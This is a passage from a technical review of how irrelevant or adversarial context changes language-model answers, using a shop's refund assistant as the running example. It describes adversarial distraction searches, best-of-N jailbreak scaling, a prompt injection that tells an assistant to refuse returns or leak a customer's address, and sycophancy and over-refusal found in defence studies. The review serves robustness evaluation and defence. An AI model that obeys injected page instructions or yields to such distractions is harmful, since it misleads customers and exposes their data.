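The damage appears in a small group of attention heads that Kukreja and colleagues call *intrusion heads*. When irrelevant text is present, these heads shift part of their attention to it, then add support for "Computers" and give less to "Berlin". "Berlin" loses support mostly because the question itself contributes less, and hardly at all because the irrelevant words count directly against it. This could explain how text with nothing worth copying still changes an answer, although nobody has traced the pathway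 in models as large as those Zhang and colleagues tested.

None of the 36 entrainment heads for capital cities was among the 20 strongest intrusion heads in the same model. The expected overlap by chance is only 0.7 heads, so finding none is no evidence of a connection between the groups, but it also can't show that they overlap less than they would by chance.

### Repairs inside the model

Kukreja and colleagues tried two repairs and measured the effect of each when the text was helpful. The first repair replaced the output of every attention head in the middle third of the layers with that head's output from a clean run. It did this only at the answer position and left the irrelevant text in the input.

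| Model | Loss recovered, short text | Loss recovered, long text | Benefit of helpful text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 54% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 57% | 60% | 58% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 90% | 71% | 45% |
| GPT-2 XL | 41% | 53% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No loss to recover | −6% | 33% |

According to the paper, the repair recovers 41% to 90% of the lost support for the answer but also removes 45% to 87% of the benefit of helpful context. Both ranges exclude Qwen2.5-7B, for which the repair didn't help with long text.

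In the other four models, the repair recovered an average of 60% of the loss from long text and removed 65% of the benefit of helpful text. Shrinking the influence of all context by about 60% would have done as well, so the repair mostly moves the models along the straight line in the plot. It also requires a clean run, which a developer can produce only by already knowing which text to leave out.

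The second repair is much more selective, stopping only about ten heads, roughly 1% of the total, from taking information from the context when the model forms its answer. Kukreja and colleagues chose heads with high intrusion scores and excluded those that fetch answers from helpful text. Across four models and four tasks, two of them with supporting documents, this recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average. When they masked the top twenty heads without the exclusion, recovery fell to 31%, probably because some of those heads also fetch answers from helpful text.

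The 57% average may be slightly high. It includes a recovery of 63% on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, but an appendix that compares the repairs on the same conditions gives 45%. Using that figure would lower the average to about 52%.

Masking seems to do little harm when the context contains only helpful text. A related mask of twenty heads lowered the probability of a correct answer stated in the context by 0.7% to 2.4%, compared with 7% to 17% for masking the heads that fetch answers. But when helpful and irrelevant text appeared together, masking the whole context made the correct answer less likely in three of the five models. Products with a search step nearly always have such mixed input, and the mask cannot separate the helpful text from the irrelevant text.

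The mask can lower accuracy when text labelled irrelevant is in fact helpful. On PubMedQA, adding one abstract raised Pythia's accuracy from 62% to 66%, but applying the mask lowered it to 57%.

These are small open models, mostly without the further training that turns a model into an assistant. Kukreja and colleagues compared one model, Llama-3.1-8B, with and without that training, and the two versions shared only six of their ten selected heads. A developer who rents a commercial model can't apply the mask, because it requires access to the model's internals.

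### Instructions and filters

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore irrelevant text. Shi and colleagues found that such instructions could help with their arithmetic problems, but those problems don't test whether the model still uses an added sentence when it is relevant. The prompt that Lee and colleagues tried on NoisyBench instead guides the model in finding and using relevant documents in a long input. Across three models and three kinds of added text, the average score rose in five of the nine combinations and fell in four.

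A filter removes text before the model uses it. Yoran and colleagues had Llama-2-13B answer each question with and without a retrieved passage. A second, much smaller model then judged whether the passage supported the answer. If it didn't, the system used the answer given without the passage. When the question was who plays Jason on *General Hospital*, a passage about an actor named Jason who plays someone else misled the model. The filter should reject that passage and use the answer given without it, which was correct.

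Random passages lowered accuracy by more than ten points on average, and the filter prevented this. But the filter also lost part of the gain from useful search results. Yoran and colleagues examined cases in which the filter rejected a passage that had helped. In about half of them, the filter was wrong. In at least a third of the rest, the passage didn't state the correct answer outright, and the model had reached it by combining the passage with information from its training. The shop's assistant often has to combine information too, such as a date of purchase and a rule.

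Lee and colleagues also tested three methods that use a language model to rewrite the prompt or keep notes for it. None noticeably improved robustness. They removed only some of the noise and occasionally threw out information the task required.

### Training with irrelevant text

Two studies of fine-tuning reach opposite conclusions. Yoran and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on about 1,000 questions, each paired with a top search result, a low-ranked one or a random passage. This model scored 3.2 points higher than one trained only on top results when both were given random passages, and 0.2 points higher when both were given top results, so it became more robust without losing its ability to use good passages. With top results, it scored 45.7 on a set of real search questions, while the best version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama without fine-tuning scored 42.4.

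When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned three reasoning models on a large and varied collection of noisy problems, scores fell in eight of nine cases, by 23% to 41%. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites existing skills. The difference from the earlier study by Yoran and colleagues is not surprising, because that study trained a model with few such skills to lose and tested it mainly on the kinds of question it was trained on. Lee and colleagues started from models that had already learned to reason at length, and tested them on tasks unlike the training data.

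Fine-tuning can also change which useful passages a model uses. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that as models are fine-tuned, they start to do better with contexts that are short, fluent and similar to the question. A team that fine-tunes its model should therefore include long and clumsily written pages, such as many returns policies, in the sensitivity test.

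Lee and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward. Rewarding correct answers alone helped in eight of nine cases, but a model can earn that reward whether it used the right passage, remembered the answer or guessed it. The researchers then added a second reward, called RARE, for copying or paraphrasing the useful information from the input while reasoning. A judge model compares the extract with a known reference.

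The combination beat the answer reward in all nine cases. Lee and colleagues report improvements over the untrained models of between 2% and 307%, but the harmonic mean exaggerates the largest. One printed gain of 55% also doesn't match the scores beside it, which give 25%. The ordinary means of the same scores rose by these numbers of points:

| Model | Random documents | Random chats | Hard negatives |
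|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.4 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 9.1 | 1.7 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Scores on clean inputs rose too, by 0.6 to 1.4 points. Several of the clean tests include documents that the model has to use, so this is reasonable evidence that the training didn't teach the models to ignore their context. But because clean scores also rose, not all of the improvement on noisy inputs is robustness. The largest model gained about two points with added text and one point without it, so the gap between its clean and noisy scores narrowed by about one point.

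The clean tests don't include the harder case, where a page should change the answer the model would otherwise give. A developer who trains with this reward still has to test that case separately, with pages such as the clearance notice.

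## How does invariance relate to adversarial robustness?

The invariance tests described so far draw irrelevant text at random, but an adversary chooses it. Suppose the shop also lists goods from outside sellers, who write their own product pages and lose money on every return. A seller could test hundreds of harmless-looking pages and publish the one that most often makes the assistant refuse a refund. Even if the shop had measured 99% invariance on random pages, it wouldn't know how often the seller would succeed.

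Let ℓ(*i*, *t*) be 1 if adding irrelevant text *t* changes the answer to question *i*, and 0 if it doesn't. For simplicity, assume that the assistant always gives the same output for the same input. The average-case failure rate is

(1/*N*) Σᵢ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that a text drawn at random from the context distribution changes the answer to question *i*. This is one minus the invariance rate. The worst-case failure rate is

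(1/*N*) Σᵢ maxₜ ℓ(*i*, *t*),

the share of questions for which at least one permitted text changes the answer.

Testers can rarely calculate the worst case, because there are too many possible texts. Instead, they search for harmful ones and report the *attack success rate*, the share of questions for which an adversary with a stated budget finds a text that causes a failure. This rate can understate the worst case, since a better search might find more failures, but it cannot overstate it.

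### A scale from random to worst-case text

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, join the two quantities in one formula, the *q*-norm. For question *i* it is

(Eₜ[ℓ(*i*, *t*)^*q*])^(1/*q*),

where Eₜ is the average over randomly drawn texts and ℓ can be any loss, meaning a number that is higher for worse outputs. At *q* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. Larger values of *q* give more weight to the most harmful texts, and at *q* = ∞ only the worst text counts.

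If the loss is always 0 or 1, raising it to a power changes nothing, and the formula reduces to *p*ᵢ^(1/*q*). For a question whose answer changes on 1% of texts, the result is 0.01 at *q* = 1, 0.1 at *q* = 2 and 0.32 at *q* = 4, and it approaches 1 as *q* grows.

For a single question, these all express the same 1% on different scales. They become informative when averaged over questions. Suppose one assistant's answer to every question flips on 1% of texts. Another assistant's answers flip on every text for 1% of questions and never flip for the rest. Both have an invariance rate of 99%.

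| *q* | Evenly fragile | Concentrated faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| ∞ | 1.00 | 0.01 |

An adversary who can find the right text will make the evenly fragile assistant fail on every question, but can't make the other assistant perform any worse.

Rice and colleagues compared an ordinary image classifier with one trained on adversarially altered images, and found that the choice of *q* can reverse which one ranks higher. They tested both on photographs with small changes. The table gives the average loss, and the last row comes from a direct search for the worst change.

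| *q* | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 2.72 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 4.99 | 0.80 |
| Direct search | 18.14 | 1.41 |

A developer who tested only random changes would choose the ordinary classifier, which is much weaker against an adversary. Random sampling also gives poor estimates at high *q*, because it rarely includes the most harmful changes. With 500 random samples per image, the ordinary classifier's estimated loss at *q* = 1,000 was 1.22. The table's estimate of 4.99 comes from a method that samples harmful changes more often.

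*Probabilistic robustness* is another compromise between the average and the worst case. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, require a classifier to withstand most changes to its input instead of all of them. Similarly, the shop could say that an assistant passes a question if no more than 0.5% of pages change its answer. The evenly fragile assistant would then fail every question, and the one with concentrated faults would pass 99% of them. If the shop allowed 2%, the evenly fragile assistant would pass every question. The shop therefore has to base the tolerance on how many pages an adversary could realistically try.

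### What repeated tries can do

The simplest adversary draws texts at random and keeps trying until one works. If each try on a question succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *n* independent tries succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With 100 tries, this adversary succeeds on 63% of questions against the evenly fragile assistant and on 1% against the assistant with concentrated faults.

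These two cases are the extremes. If success probabilities average 1% per try, any other spread of them over questions gives an attack success rate between 1% and 63% after 100 tries. The table adds an intermediate case in which the probabilities follow a Beta distribution (a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1) with α = 0.1 and β = 9.9. With these parameters, most questions are very hard to flip and a few are easy.

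| Tries per question | Evenly fragile | Beta distribution | Concentrated faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 37% | 1% |

Reporting only the first row gives no information about the other rows, but the strict rate, which counts a question only if its answer survives every context tried, gives some. When the answers don't vary between runs, one minus the strict rate over *M* random texts equals the attack success rate of an adversary with *M* random tries.

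Real models probably lie between the extremes. Zhang and colleagues found that a small share of questions accounted for most of the change in their tests, which suggests concentrated faults. But they ran each question only twice with each of their ten contexts, too few runs to tell whether the change in a question's results came mostly from one context or a little from each. WTD can't distinguish these cases either, because it averages over texts, whereas an adversary selects them.

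Run-to-run randomness also helps anyone who can try again. If an assistant gets every question wrong in 1% of clean runs (those without added text), 100 clean runs will produce at least one error on 63% of questions. A customer who resubmits a request until the assistant grants a refund benefits whether the wording or luck was responsible. To measure the effect of the added text, a tester needs a baseline with the same number of clean tries.

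### Rankings that depend on the budget

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how the success of *jailbreaks* grows with the number of tries. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. They differ from irrelevant context, but the arithmetic of repeated tries is the same for both.

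On a single try against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly alters letters succeeded less often than one that uses a trained model, which would wrongly suggest that the random attack is less dangerous. The random attack overtook the other at 15 tries, and after 1,000 tries it had succeeded on 93% of the harmful requests, compared with 75% for the trained model.

Running 1,000 tries on every question takes a lot of compute, so the researchers predict the result from 100. Extrapolating directly from each question's observed success rate underestimates how often an adversary would succeed, because it treats a question with no successes in 100 tries as impossible to break. If the true success rate is 0.5% per try, an adversary has a 61% chance of failing all 100 tries but will almost certainly succeed within 1,000.

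Feng, Liu and colleagues fit a Beta distribution to the success counts instead. They then use

ASR(*N*) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)^α,

where ASR(*n*) is the attack success rate measured after *n* tries, *N* is the larger budget and α comes from the fitted distribution. A small α means that many questions are very hard to break, so success rises slowly. For the Beta column above, the formula predicts 38% at 1,000 tries from the result at 100, close to the exact 37%.

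Across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, the predictions for 1,000 tries missed the measured rate by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 for the obvious method. The fitted curve applies only to the attack and questions it came from, so it can't predict what an adversary will achieve by switching to a better attack.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates are invalid for reasons like these. Studies of attacks often compare a method that gets one try with a method that gets many. They liken this to a drug trial that compares three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one.

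Their own experiment shows why the spread over questions matters in practice. They estimated the chance of success on a single try for each of 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures. The average chance changed little except at the highest temperatures, while the spread across prompts changed greatly. At low temperature a model's output hardly varies, so a prompt tends to succeed almost every time or almost never. With more randomness, an adversary who can retry has more prompts to exploit, even when the average barely changes.

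Chouldechova and colleagues want every attack success rate to be reported with a definition of success, the distribution of the adversary's goals, and the conditions of the attack, including what the adversary knows and can change. For an invariance test, the shop should also publish the number of tries per question and the success rate for each question. Readers can then work out how the result would change with more tries of the same kind, which they can't do from a single average.

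### Searching for harmful irrelevant text

A search can find texts that random sampling would almost never produce. *Breaking Focus* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Adaptive Distraction*) used language models to write distractions for multiple-choice questions and to answer the altered questions. In the main experiments, the same model did both. The search kept building on the distractions that lowered the answering model's success rate the most. A separate check rejected additions that changed the question's meaning or made it too long.

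The averages below cover seven models from 2024.

| Version of the question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean | 84% |
| Longer wording, same meaning | 76% |
| Distraction written without a search | 77% |
| Distraction found by the search | 32% |

Without a search, the distractions did no more harm than longer wording. But the 32% probably overstates how often the search succeeds on ordinary questions, because the algorithm saves only the questions on which it made a model fail every attempt. The search still succeeded on 53% to 59% of questions on four models when the difficult cases were not filtered out first.

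The search aims each distraction at a particular wrong answer, so many of the distractions it finds are likely to be hard negatives. This may explain why the same questions tended to be fragile across models. For any two models, about 82% of questions were breakable for both or for neither, compared with roughly half by chance. Zhang and colleagues found almost no such agreement with invented words. The questions that random text disturbs may therefore be a poor guide to the questions an adversary can exploit.

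CatAttack is a method for finding short texts that cause wrong answers on many questions without being adapted to each one. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) ran the search on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model than the reasoning models they wanted to test. An attacking model revised each of 1,618 mathematics problems up to 20 times, stopping early if V3 answered wrongly. The attack succeeded on 574 problems, or 35%.

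About 20% of those altered problems (114) also appeared to lead the stronger DeepSeek R1 to a wrong answer. People checked these by hand and found that only 60% kept the original meaning. R1's answer was actually wrong in about 80% of those, which leaves around 55 genuine successes. A search for texts that change the answer will also find texts that change the question, so examples found by search need more checking than random ones.

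The researchers chose three additions that didn't depend on the problem and tested them on 225 new problems. R1 answered 4.5% of the problems wrong with at least one of the three additions, three times its baseline of 1.5%. A smaller model trained on R1's outputs reached 8.0%, 2.83 times its baseline.

These multiples are weaker evidence than they seem. The 4.5% is the share of problems the model got wrong at least once in three tries, so a fair baseline would also have used three tries. If the 1.5% baseline is the error rate of a single clean run, three clean runs could produce at least one error on up to 4.4% of problems. The corresponding limit for the smaller model is 8.2%, slightly above its measured 8.0%. The real figures would be lower because clean errors tend to fall on the same hard problems.

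The results for individual additions avoid this problem. A question suggesting a wrong number, which is a misleading hint, doubled R1's error rate. General advice about saving money, which could be relevant to a problem about money, multiplied it by 1.7. The only plainly irrelevant addition was a fact about cats. It more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer according to the paper's abstract, but in the results table it multiplied the error rate by only 1.0 for R1 and 1.24 for the smaller model.

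An adversary may also want to raise costs without changing any answer. With the additions, responses were more than 1.5 times their original length in 28% of cases for R1 and 26% for OpenAI's o1. Reasoning length also varies between clean runs, so some of these increases would have occurred without the additions.

### Forecasting rare failures

Even without an adversary, a product that handles millions of questions will receive combinations that no test included. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the worst of these from a small sample. For each query, they estimate the probability of a failure as well as recording whether one occurred. This estimate can be informative even if no failure occurred in the test.

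Let *Q*(*n*) be the failure probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that the highest values often follow a power law:

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *c* × *n*^(−*b*),

where *c* and *b* are constants. They fit it to the ten highest probabilities in the sample and extend the line.

Suppose the shop tests 1,000 pairs of questions and pages. One pair in 100 has a failure probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. Then −ln *Q* falls by one third, from 6.9 to 4.6, and the formula predicts the same proportional drop for every further tenfold increase.

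| One pair in | Failure probability above | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1,000 | 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |

The shop can also estimate the chance of at least one failure in the whole deployment. If 100,000 pairs each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, there is a 63% chance that at least one will fail.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on queries asking for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% of all forecasts were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that were off by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of at least about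 3,000 on average. These misses mostly involved tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

In another experiment, which is closer to an invariance test, they varied the instructions that set up a model as an assistant in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful choice were off by about five percentage points on average.

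The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and the researchers tested it only up to a thousandfold increase in scale. It suits the shop's random product pages as long as the catalogue doesn't change, but it doesn't cover the seller who revises a page after seeing each refusal, because those pages come from a different distribution. Certified bounds that rely on random draws have the same limit.

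### Prompt injection is a different test

A *prompt injection* is an instruction hidden in text that the system reads as data. A seller might write instructions on a page for the assistant to refuse all returns or to send the seller the customer's address, whereas the page about a folding chair contains no instructions.

This difference changes what counts as a failure. The tester checks whether the answer stays the same when the added text is irrelevant, but for an injection must check whether the system followed the hidden instruction. An assistant could approve the kettle refund correctly and also send the address, which would pass a test of the refund alone. An assistant that notices the injection and refers the case to staff would fail the same test, although it may have done the right thing.

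Handling an injection requires the system to recognise who is entitled to give it instructions, whereas handling an irrelevant page requires it to recognise that the content has no bearing on the question. An order to refuse all returns is relevant to a question about returns, and the assistant should obey it if it comes from the shop.

Results on one test therefore don't carry over to the other. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) put four models through 4,473 tests. With interfering context, stability scores were 0.97 for OpenAI's o4-mini, 0.95 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.73 for Phi-4-mini and 0.68 for GPT-4o-mini. The scores measure how similar a model's outputs stay, so they aren't invariance rates. All four models failed on conflicting instructions, including the two whose outputs hardly changed with interfering context.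 Conflicting instructions don't have to come from an adversary, but a model that can't tell which of two instructions to follow is unlikely to resist a hidden one.

### Does training for consistency help against an adversary?

*Consistency training* teaches a model to respond to an altered prompt as it would to the clean one. Most of the evidence concerns jailbreaks and *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer each clean prompt, then trained it to give the same reply when the prompt also contained a jailbreak or a user's opinion. On ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, the jailbreak success rate fell from 67.8% to 2.9%.

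The model also refused more harmless requests. An alternative method, which makes the model's internal activations consistent instead of its replies, gave less protection but caused fewer refusals:

| Training target | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Same reply | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Same activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |

These averages cover two sets of jailbreaks and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much, the problem of excessive invariance.

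The jailbreaks in that study came from fixed sets, and a defence can do well on a fixed set without stopping an adversary who adapts to the defence. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, tested models against both fixed and adaptive attacks. For the adaptive attacks, they trained a separate attacking model against each target, rewarding it when the target produced harmful output. On three small open models without consistency training, fixed jailbreaks succeeded 32% to 38% of the time, while the adaptive attacker succeeded on 97% of requests on average.

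They then compared two ways of training for consistency. One trains on replies written in advance, as Irpan and colleagues did. In the *on-policy* version, the model writes its own reply to the altered prompt, and a frozen copy that sees only the clean prompt scores each token. The results for two of the models were:

| Model | Training | Fixed jailbreaks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
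|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Replies written in advance | 0% | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B | On-policy | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Replies written in advance | 4% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | On-policy | 0% | 1% |

For Qwen3-4B, the two methods showed no clear difference against the fixed jailbreaks, but they did against the adaptive attacker. The third model, gpt-oss-20b, resisted about equally well with either method. The paper gives inconsistent averages for the attacker's success against replies written in advance: 5% in the results, 13% in the abstract and 87% in the introduction. The results for the individual models fit the 5% figure.

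The test used only 100 harmful requests, so even a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. It also covers only this attacker and its training budget. Training gpt-oss-20b on replies written in advance provided part of the protection but reduced the model's accuracy to single digits on three general benchmarks. On-policy training preserved much more of its ability.

Han and colleagues also report an invariance rate for sycophancy, which measures how often a model gives the same answer to a multiple-choice question with and without a statement promoting a wrong answer. After on-policy training, this rate was above 88% for all three models they tested for sycophancy. The statement is a misleading hint, not irrelevant context, and the remaining disagreement includes run-to-run randomness. Their *biased reasoning rate* partly removes that randomness by subtracting how often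 the model picks the promoted answer without the statement. This rate fell to between 1% and 3%, so most of the remaining disagreement isn't a shift towards the promoted answer.

Training against one kind of manipulation sometimes helps with another. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* that training a model to give the same reply with or without a jailbreak also reduced sycophancy. Training on sycophancy helped against jailbreaks when the training target was a particular set of internal activations. The researchers also tested one model, Gemma 3 27B, in conversations where a user repeatedly rejects its answers. All three methods that train the model's internals increased the signs of distress in its replies, while training it to give the same reply nearly eliminated them.

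None of these studies trains a model on plainly irrelevant text and then measures its resistance to an adversary. Huang and colleagues came closest by training three small models on the distractions their search had found. Accuracy on other distractions from the same collection rose from 20% to 68% for Phi-3.5-mini, and from 21% to 44% for Qwen2.5-7B. Telling models to focus on the essential information changed accuracy by less than three percentage points. The researchers don't report a new search against the trained models, so the gains could shrink once an adversary adapts.

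Consistency training also depends on the clean answer being right. Irpan and colleagues used only harmful requests that the model already refused when asked directly, because otherwise the training could make the model consistently unsafe. Gautam and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Africa and Mani that found consistency training can reinforce misaligned behaviour a model already has. If the shop's assistant wrongly refuses refunds on clean inputs, the same training would teach it to refuse them whatever else is in the input. Its invariance rate and its resistance to the seller's pages would then both appear to improve.
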